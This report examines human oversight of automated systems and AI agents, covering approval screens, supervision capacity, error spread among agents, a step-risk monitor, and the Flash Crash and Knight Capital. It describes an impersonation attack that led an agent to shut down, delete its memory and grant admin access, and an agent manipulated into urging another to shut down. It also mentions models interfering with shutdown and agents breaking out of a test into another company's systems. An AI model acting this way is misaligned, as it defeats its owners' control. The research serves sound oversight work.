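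Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave professional pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator. Every pilot shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified 80 percent of the images correctly and the most experienced 82 percent. When it was wrong, the figures were 20 and 46 percent. In both experiments, people had the evidence they needed to reject the machine's output. Many approval screens don't show that evidence. The one in the invoice chain, for example, shows only "approved".

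People who leave decisions to a machine can also be slow to take over when it fails, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had participants make navigation decisions with help from a computer that later stopped working. Those who had left the whole decision to the computer understood the situation less well than those who had kept a part in it, and participants with a poorer understanding took longer to decide after the failure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarizes later research similarly: more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but it worsens recovery when the automation fails. A company that measures only routine performance will not detect this slower or poorer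 recovery.

### Taking back control of a car

Research on automated driving gives the best measurements of how quickly a person can step in. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Takeover time usually runs from a warning, or from the event that calls for action, to the driver's first response on the wheel or pedals. The average times for different test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. Individual drivers vary more widely than these group averages. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

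When there is no urgency, drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated vehicle. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers take control at their own pace in a simulator, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

A driver who has touched the wheel doesn't necessarily understand the traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and judge their speeds. Placement stopped improving once the scenes lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over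 from the automation.

The 2.7 seconds in the timing condition covers only noticing and the first physical response. Somebody who also needs to know what to do may take ten times as long. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers less time than that, warning them either five or seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given the shorter warning decided sooner, but they generally responded worse.

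Most of these experiments took place in simulators, where a collision hurts nobody, and the participants usually knew they might have to take over. A commuter whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year has much less reason to be ready.

### How many machines one person can supervise

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can operate, a number it calls "fan-out". In a common version of the formula, if a machine can work unattended for a time N and then needs attention for a time I, one person can handle N/I + 1 machines. An AI agent that works for six minutes and then needs two minutes of somebody's time gives a fan-out of four. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines never need attention at the same time and that the person never rests.

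Experiments suggest that performance falls before people reach that limit. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, participants performed worse on three measures and understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. At that threshold, the person with a fan-out of four could safely supervise only two agents, and 600 payments an hour at 30 seconds each would need eight reviewers rather than the five needed if reviewers could be busy all the time.

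People seem to manage far fewer AI agents than missiles, because each agent needs more attention. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once. The developers often failed to notice when an agent had met an error or stopped to ask a question. In a later experiment, 16 developers at one company had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks. With their usual tools, they ran an average of 2.31 agents at the busiest moment and finished an average of 4.19 tasks. A dashboard that showed which agent needed attention raised these averages to 3.25 agents and 5.69 tasks.

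Output clearly rose, but the experiment didn't require anyone to review the code, so it can't show whether developers with more agents also let more faults through. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat the number of agents an expert can reliably oversee as an open question, and expect it to vary with the task. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, the time available is among the strongest predictors of how well people take over when they supervise several machines remotely, often ahead of experience.

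### Frequent requests for approval

Experiments support fatigue as a cause of careless approval less clearly than the popularity of that explanation suggests. The idea is that people who face too many requests get tired and stop reading them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of errands and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. Each person in a third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending,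 deleting and private data.

The group that saw the most prompts, 18, also blocked the largest share of overreaching actions, about 60 percent. The second group saw 10 prompts and blocked 54 percent, while the third saw 10.9 on average and blocked only 40 percent. Members of the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. All three groups felt about equally in control.

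Yan's result doesn't refute the fatigue explanation, because sessions lasted about 11 minutes and fatigue may take days to develop. The result also calls for caution because Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so not everyone was randomly assigned to a group. Some of the "overreach" was also fairly welcome, since most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But the experiment shows that cutting prompts by 40 percent doesn't by itself make people more careful with the rest.

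A longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, followed smartphone users for three weeks. When the users installed apps, they saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested, and they heeded these warnings much less by the end. The decline was smaller for users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Outside experiments, people sometimes stop reviewing prompts altogether. Of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

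People check less under time pressure, as they do when tired. In interviews for Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some regular users of AI said that when rushed, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. These are recollections, though, and the driving experiments provide firmer evidence about short deadlines.

### What reviewers see

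The content of a request can matter as much as the number of requests. A handoff that looks harmless on its own can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks for permission to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows.

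Their experiment compared four approval screens. Each of 80 volunteers used one screen to make 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. The last column of the table uses the median decision time to calculate how many decisions a reviewer could make per hour without pausing.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Requests per hour |
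|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 221 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 154 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 93 |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 108 |

Under the workload condition, a company that gives its reviewers a bare prompt needs fewer than half as many reviewers as one that gives them a full log, but it also approves more than half of the unsafe requests. Reviewers using the screen with the combined effect approved the smallest share of unsafe requests and worked faster than those using the log. However, the difference in unsafe approvals between that screen and the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the screen's rate was 7.9 percentage points lower, with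 a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

These results fit the claim that chains are harder to supervise than single actions, though the groups are small. People using the log approved 29 of 80 unsafe requests (36 percent) when the danger came from earlier steps, and 10 of 40 (25 percent) when it was visible in the request itself. The length of the chain made almost no difference. People using the log approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests in 12-step workflows and 19 of 60 in shorter ones. Having to connect a request with an earlier step seems to make it hard to judge, however many steps there are.

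The high rate of unsafe requests makes the screens look more practical than they would be at work. If only 1 request in 100 were unsafe and reviewers with the best screen kept the same error rates, then out of 10,000 requests they would stop about 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. Few companies would tolerate that many wrong refusals for long. Wolfe's luggage experiment suggests that reviewers would adapt by approving more requests, both legitimate and unsafe.

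People also have trouble checking finished work. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. More skilled programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

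An agent's own account of its work can also mislead a reviewer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm work with an agent that uses a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. On a harder task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight means little unless the person can see what is happening independently of the agent. The participant ordering pizza could have checked the cart in the open browser but didn't.

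Some comparisons favour supervision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested whether manipulative website designs could trick people, who did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. Hossain and colleagues describe the result as mixed, with people better at avoiding the manipulation when they oversaw the agent, but with narrower attention and a higher mental load. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, and reports that the choice of strategy may affect how often people encounter a bad action more than whether they can correct it. If this holds more widely, a company would gain more from preventing bad actions than from changing who supervises the agents.

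### Better displays, forced delay and practice

Displays reliably save time, but accuracy is harder to improve. In an experiment on coding agents, *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that a visual summary of an agent's steps cut the average time to answer a question about them from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements beside the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, which would give a reviewer less reason to reject its work.

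Another approach is to make people slow down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals using advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. As a group, these three designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. They didn't eliminate it, and they helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by staff preference may well choose a worse one.

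Training works best when it includes failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the software fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice alone might explain some of that improvement, because the study had no comparison group that didn't see its earlier results.

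The effect of a single failure may not last. Programmers fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people need regular reminders. Wolfe and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) and found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep catching rare targets afterwards.

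Airport security already uses a version of this method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether the response was correct. A company could test its payment chain the same way by mixing altered invoices in with real ones and telling reviewers soon afterwards which they had missed. The company would need a separate automatic block on the altered invoices, since reviewers will approve some of them.

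## Experiments on AI agents that hand work to one another

When a reviewer misses a fault, the next system in the chain acts on it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how far such faults spread among AI agents and how much a checking step helps. Others tested whether software can warn of trouble several steps ahead, and whom an agent obeys when told to stop.

### Error rates with and without a check

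In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four ways of connecting several agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The tasks ranged from financial analysis to software repair.

| Arrangement | Who checks an agent's work | Tasks failed | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
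|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 53.4% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | Nobody; a program joins their answers | 63.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | The other agents, in a debate | 52.3% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent | 53.7% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinating agent and some of the others | 54.8% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, taken from logs, of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. It cannot mean that unchecked agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900 percent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in the table give 1.18 for independent agents.

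*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that this ratio cannot exceed the number of agents if they err independently and any one error spoils the joint result. The earlier calculation of how errors compound made the same assumptions. Under them, three unchecked agents fail at most three times as often as one.

Checks by other agents reduced errors modestly. In the three arrangements with a check, agents made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6 percent more than a single agent. A coordinating agent was best at catching omissions. Single agents left out information established earlier in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, and a coordinator cut this to 8.3 percent. It was less useful for calculation errors that built up gradually, reducing them from a range of 20.9 to 24.1 percent to 18.3 percent. An ordinary program can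 redo a calculation exactly, so a company has little reason to leave that check to a second agent.

None of these arrangements is a simple chain in which each agent acts on the previous agent's output. The closest test used planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Every group of agents did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on these tasks. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, the groups did 57 to 81 percent better than a single agent.

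Kim and colleagues attribute the poor planning results mostly to communication between agents, which uses up part of a fixed budget and leaves less for the task. Although the results look like evidence that errors spread from agent to agent, the error amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on performance in their statistical model of all 260 combinations (p = 0.66).

### Following one error from agent to agent

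*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked the spread of an error by planting a false statement in the first agent's instructions and recording what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, the share rose in steps as one agent after another adopted the error.

The error can spread faster in a network where each agent receives messages from several others, because repeated exposure makes an agent more likely to adopt it. Suppose each neighbour that has the error independently passes it on with probability 0.3. An agent with one such neighbour adopts the error 30 percent of the time, but an agent with three adopts it about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). A chain is easier to interrupt than a network, because a person or program only has to block one handoff to protect every later agent. An ordinary mistake might spread less readily than this planted one, because agents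 are built to follow their instructions.

Later agents in a chain don't always check what they receive. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, yet the chain gave a confident answer. In another case, agents criticised one another's answers and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, which shows that adding reviewers can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones.

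Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) classified failures that nobody had planted. Its collection now holds 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks, sorted into 14 types of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). In an earlier edition with just over 200 logs, about 42 percent of failures came from the design of the system or the agents' instructions, 37 percent from misunderstandings between agents, and 21 percent from poor checking of the result, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These shares are approximate, since *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages changed in a later revision.

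Handoffs caused a large minority of the failures, but many came from flaws that a single agent could also have had. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that people classified the early logs and agreed closely with one another, while a language model labelled the larger collection. The paper also reports that better instructions alone did not fix the failures, which required changes to how the systems were built.

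*AgenTracer* (2025) cites the same research for failure rates of up to 86.7 percent. That is the worst result among the frameworks, and it doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes the gains from using several agents instead of one as often minimal, which matches the averages in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

### Gradual drift

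In the experiments so far, at least one agent made an identifiable mistake. But in gradual drift, each step looks reasonable and only the sequence crosses a limit. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, for example, an agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and later asked to send that file to an auditor.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such sequences. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet, perform 40 simulated office and technical tasks several times each, for a total of 357 runs. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They used fixed rules to convert these three facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that had seen sensitive data and then used the network irreversibly was classed as "violated".

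They then estimated how often agents moved from each level to the next. An agent at "mild" moved to "violated" at the next step 13 percent of the time and stayed at "mild" 74 percent of the time. Otherwise it moved up, nearly always to "elevated", where the risk of a violation was 7 percent per step. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24 percent. Within five steps it is about 46 percent overall and 85 percent for communication tasks alone.

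The monitor raises an alarm when this probability exceeds a limit set for the type of task. On 72 runs held out for testing, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7 percent) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8 percent). A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 52.6 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2 percent of safe runs. Showing this model the three most recent actions raised the two figures to 57.9 and 47.1 percent.

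The type of task explains most of the monitor's success. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). The monitor did about as well. Its advantage over such a rule is that it does not have to flag a task until an agent has begun to handle sensitive data.

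The definition of a violation is also broad. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that their rules can't detect what an email contains, so an agent that removed every personal detail before sending a summary could still be counted as leaking data. They also say that every agent would eventually violate safety if it ran unsupervised forever. This follows from the model, in which risk accumulates until it reaches "violated", but real agents usually finish a task and stop.

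### Whether 3.7 steps give a person time

On average, the monitor raised its alarm 3.7 steps before the violation, and most warnings came between two and seven steps ahead. Whether that gives a person time to intervene depends on how long a step takes, which the study doesn't report. At one second per step, the average warning lasts 3.7 seconds, about enough for a driver to put a hand on the wheel. At ten seconds per step, it lasts 37 seconds. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 33 to 39 seconds when they had enough information to judge a request, so about half of them would still be reading. The average warning would cover the 380-second response in the theory section only if each step took at least 103 seconds.

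The early warning is also hard to evaluate. At the "mild" level, the agent may only have read a customer file, which the task probably requires. A person who receives the warning has to judge what the agent is likely to do next, before there is any evidence of wrongdoing.

The company can solve the timing problem by letting the monitor pause the agent. The monitor can look up a probability in less than a microsecond, and Dhodapkar and Pishori list a pause for human approval as one possible response. As with any approval step, this works only if reviewers can keep up with the alarms. If 1 task in 100 would end in a violation and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, reviewers would see about 12 false alarms for each real one.

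### Stop orders from the wrong person

A stop command can be dangerous if the wrong person can give it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents on separate virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, the agent compared the account's permanent ID with the name and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There it complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

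A stop command therefore has to be authenticated, which means checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it. Otherwise, a fraudster could switch off the agent that checks invoices and then submit a false one. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord ID to the agent's instructions, but this works only on Discord. A more reliable design would have a separate program check a secret key and end the agent's process, so that stopping the agent would not depend on its own judgment of who sent the command.

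Authentication can also shut out the real owner. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had stolen the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate and confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said was stolen. They were right to refuse because the claim was false, but a real owner whose accounts had been stolen would have had no way to stop them. Owners need a second way to identify themselves, set up before anything goes wrong. Identification also takes time, which is part of the time needed to obtain authority under the timing condition.

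An agent can also keep responding after it promises to stop. One agent had published a researcher's name without consent, and the researcher pressed it into one concession after another until it agreed to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied whenever somebody new wrote to it because it had no function for blocking messages. When its owner told it that the server belonged to the agent, it agreed to stay.

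One agent also tried to stop others. A researcher had persuaded it to follow rules in a document that the researcher could edit. After the researcher added a "security test day" to the document, the agent emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. It also sent the document to a third agent without being asked. But agents can pass on warnings this way too. When one agent learned that another had moved a file at a researcher's request, it warned that the request looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

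In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown or another agent's, but these tests don't measure how often this happens in real use.

### From staged tasks to deployed chains

Causing a failure once in a staged test proves that it is possible, but a single unsuccessful attempt proves much less. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found the weakness in the private channel. Neither result shows how often the failure would occur at a company, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and most of the agents' actions followed a human prompt.

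Rates from staged tasks also depend on the tasks the experimenters chose. More than half of the runs in *SafetyDrift* ended in a violation, partly because Dhodapkar and Pishori built opportunities for violations into their tasks. A company whose agents mostly repair software would probably see violations in a far smaller share of runs.

Comparisons within one experiment are more likely to carry over. Kim and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks with and without a check, so the difference between the two failure rates is better evidence than either rate alone. But their newest models date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks, so there may be less reason to divide work among agents as models improve.

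Most experiments also keep all the agents under one owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. When agents have separate owners and private information, some of the failures found in that study disappear and new ones arise. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent could have done part of the work. The payment chain crosses a boundary between owners when the order reaches the bank.

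A simulation leaves out the controls that surround a real system, such as a bank's fraud checks or a colleague who knows the supplier. It also leaves out some of the ways agents can cause harm, although agents don't always stay inside the test. In July 2026, Perez recounts, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company can learn some of what a simulation misses by planting harmless errors in a copy of its own chain. It would see which handoffs let the errors through, and could use the logs to measure the time per step, which *SafetyDrift* doesn't report.

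## Accident investigations in automated trading

Regulators reconstructed two accidents in American share trading in unusual detail. The first was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. In the second, on 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital flooded the market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes. In both cases, people were at work while the programs traded.

### A program sells 75,000 contracts

The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their account of the Flash Crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September 2010. Before the crash, investors were already worried that Greece would default on its debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of American shares had fallen about 2.5 percent. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share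 index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The Reuters article *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge* identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the whole market's trading volume from the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

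This rule treats heavy trading as a sign that the market can absorb more sales. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. That works when the buyers intend to keep what they buy. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program's own sales add to it.

The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months. It combined selling by hand with several programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May 2010, it sold the same number in about 20 minutes. Market conditions probably differed, which limits the comparison, but the company already knew a slower way to sell.

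High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, as the price fell about 3 percent. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

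At 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the fund program's rule, that volume alone justified selling another 2,430 contracts in the next minute. Standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

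| New York time | What the programs did | What a person could have known and done |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | The sale had not begun | The fund's staff knew the size of the sale and the state of the market. They could set a price limit or sell more slowly. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | The fund's program sold, mostly to other programs | The fund's staff could track their own sales and suspend them. Other traders did not know how much was still to come. |
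| 2:41 to 2:45:13 | The price fell steeply and the fund's program sped up | Anyone could see the fall, but only the fund's staff could readily connect it with their order. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves | A person had time to press a stop button, but not to find out why the price was falling. |
| 2:45:28 to 2:45:33 | The futures exchange's system paused trading | Traders could enter, change or cancel orders. |
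| 2:45:33 to about 2:51 | The price recovered while the fund's program kept selling | The fund's staff could still suspend the sale, but they were now getting better prices. |

The 380-second response in the invoice example would have fitted between 2:32 and 2:41, when there was little sign that this sale was dangerous, but not in the 268 seconds between 2:41 and the pause. Somebody who waited for a steep fall before starting to investigate would therefore have been too late.

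### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to prevent cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. According to *The Flash Crash*, an article in the Journal of Finance, the exchange accepts new orders, changes and cancellations during a pause but executes no trades, then reopens with an auction.

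The price had fallen as low as 1,056. Terrence Duffy, the executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the US Senate that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and that the price climbed more than 40 points in the next three minutes (Duffy, 2010).

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders a chance to supply the missing offers to buy. In separate testimony, CME Group noted that the futures stopped falling when trading paused, while the stock market continued down. The company had a commercial interest in this explanation and was urging regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. Buyers might have returned without a pause once prices were low enough. Still, a fall that had lasted more than four minutes ended within seconds of the pause, and the staff report describes selling pressure easing and buying interest growing while trading was stopped.

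The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, averaging about 2,700 a minute. After the pause, it sold the remaining 40,000 in less than six minutes, at about 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising. The market therefore recovered without anybody stopping the program that, according to the regulators, had set off the fall. Enough buyers had returned for the program to sell faster without driving the price down.

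### Programs that stopped one at a time

In the stock market, many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically when prices moved beyond set limits. As intended, the pauses gave each firm's staff time to assess the risk before trading again. But they also removed buyers from the market while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

The staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, and some of their information was late. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). Some staff feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms withdrew completely, while others returned to trading by hand but could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded,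 because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

With so few genuine offers left, some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Firms post these to meet a formal duty to quote but never expect to trade at them. Shares in large companies briefly sold for a penny. Most had returned to ordinary prices by about 3:00, after staff had checked their data and resumed trading.

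A firm that pauses its own trading can protect itself while making the market more dangerous. When firms paused on their own, sellers were left trading without enough buyers. The futures exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could push the price down during the halt.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator, FINRA, cancelled every trade made at least 60 percent away from the security's 2:40 price. A sale at 59 percent below that price still stood. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, out of about 7.1 million in those 20 minutes according to SEC slides (2010).

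The chance that trades would be cancelled also discouraged some firms from trading during the crash. Suppose a firm buys a share for $10 and sells it for $30. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, the firm owes its buyer a share it doesn't own. The staff report lists this risk among the factors firms considered when deciding whether to resume trading. A rule that makes mistakes reversible can therefore make people less willing to step in while a mistake is happening.

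### The dispute over what caused the crash

According to the staff report, the cause was a combination of unsettled markets, one very large automated sale and other programs' responses to it. The SEC's edition includes a note that the two commissions themselves take no view on the findings.

CME Group objected to the emphasis on a single order. It argued that the fund had a legitimate reason to sell, split its order into small pieces, accounted for less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran, and sold more than half the contracts after prices had begun to rise. The staff's own figures support the last point.

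A share of volume can understate the effect of an order, however, because much of the volume came from traders who bought and resold the same contracts. The staff separately counted trades by "fundamental" traders, who buy or sell to change what they hold. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000. The difference, about 30,000, was less than the 35,000 that the fund's program sold. If everyone else had behaved the same way, there would have been no such imbalance without the fund's order. But other traders would have responded to different prices, so this calculation supports the staff's explanation without proving it.

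*The Flash Crash* compares transaction records from 6 May with those from the three previous days and finds that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. They normally avoid large holdings, and they kept doing so when the market urgently needed somebody to buy and hold. This suggests that their programs were working normally.

Five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. Large false offers to sell can make other traders expect prices to fall. The authorities alleged that Sarao's orders had also contributed to the crash by helping to unbalance the market beforehand. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea didn't establish that he had caused the crash.

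Researchers who later examined the market data and built a simulation considered it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, even if they were illegal. They found the staff report's explanation consistent with the data, but warned that any claim about causation needs heavy qualification. The exchange had also looked for misconduct soon after the event, and CME Group told the SEC in a filing that a review of more than 3 million system messages had so far found no evidence of improper or illegal activity.

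The exchange's circuit breaker responded to price movements, so it would have stopped trading whether the pressure came from a mutual fund, a spoofer or ordinary fear.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital had no such halt on the system that failed. The official account of the failure is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings. The New Jersey firm handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. A program called SMARS received customers' "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

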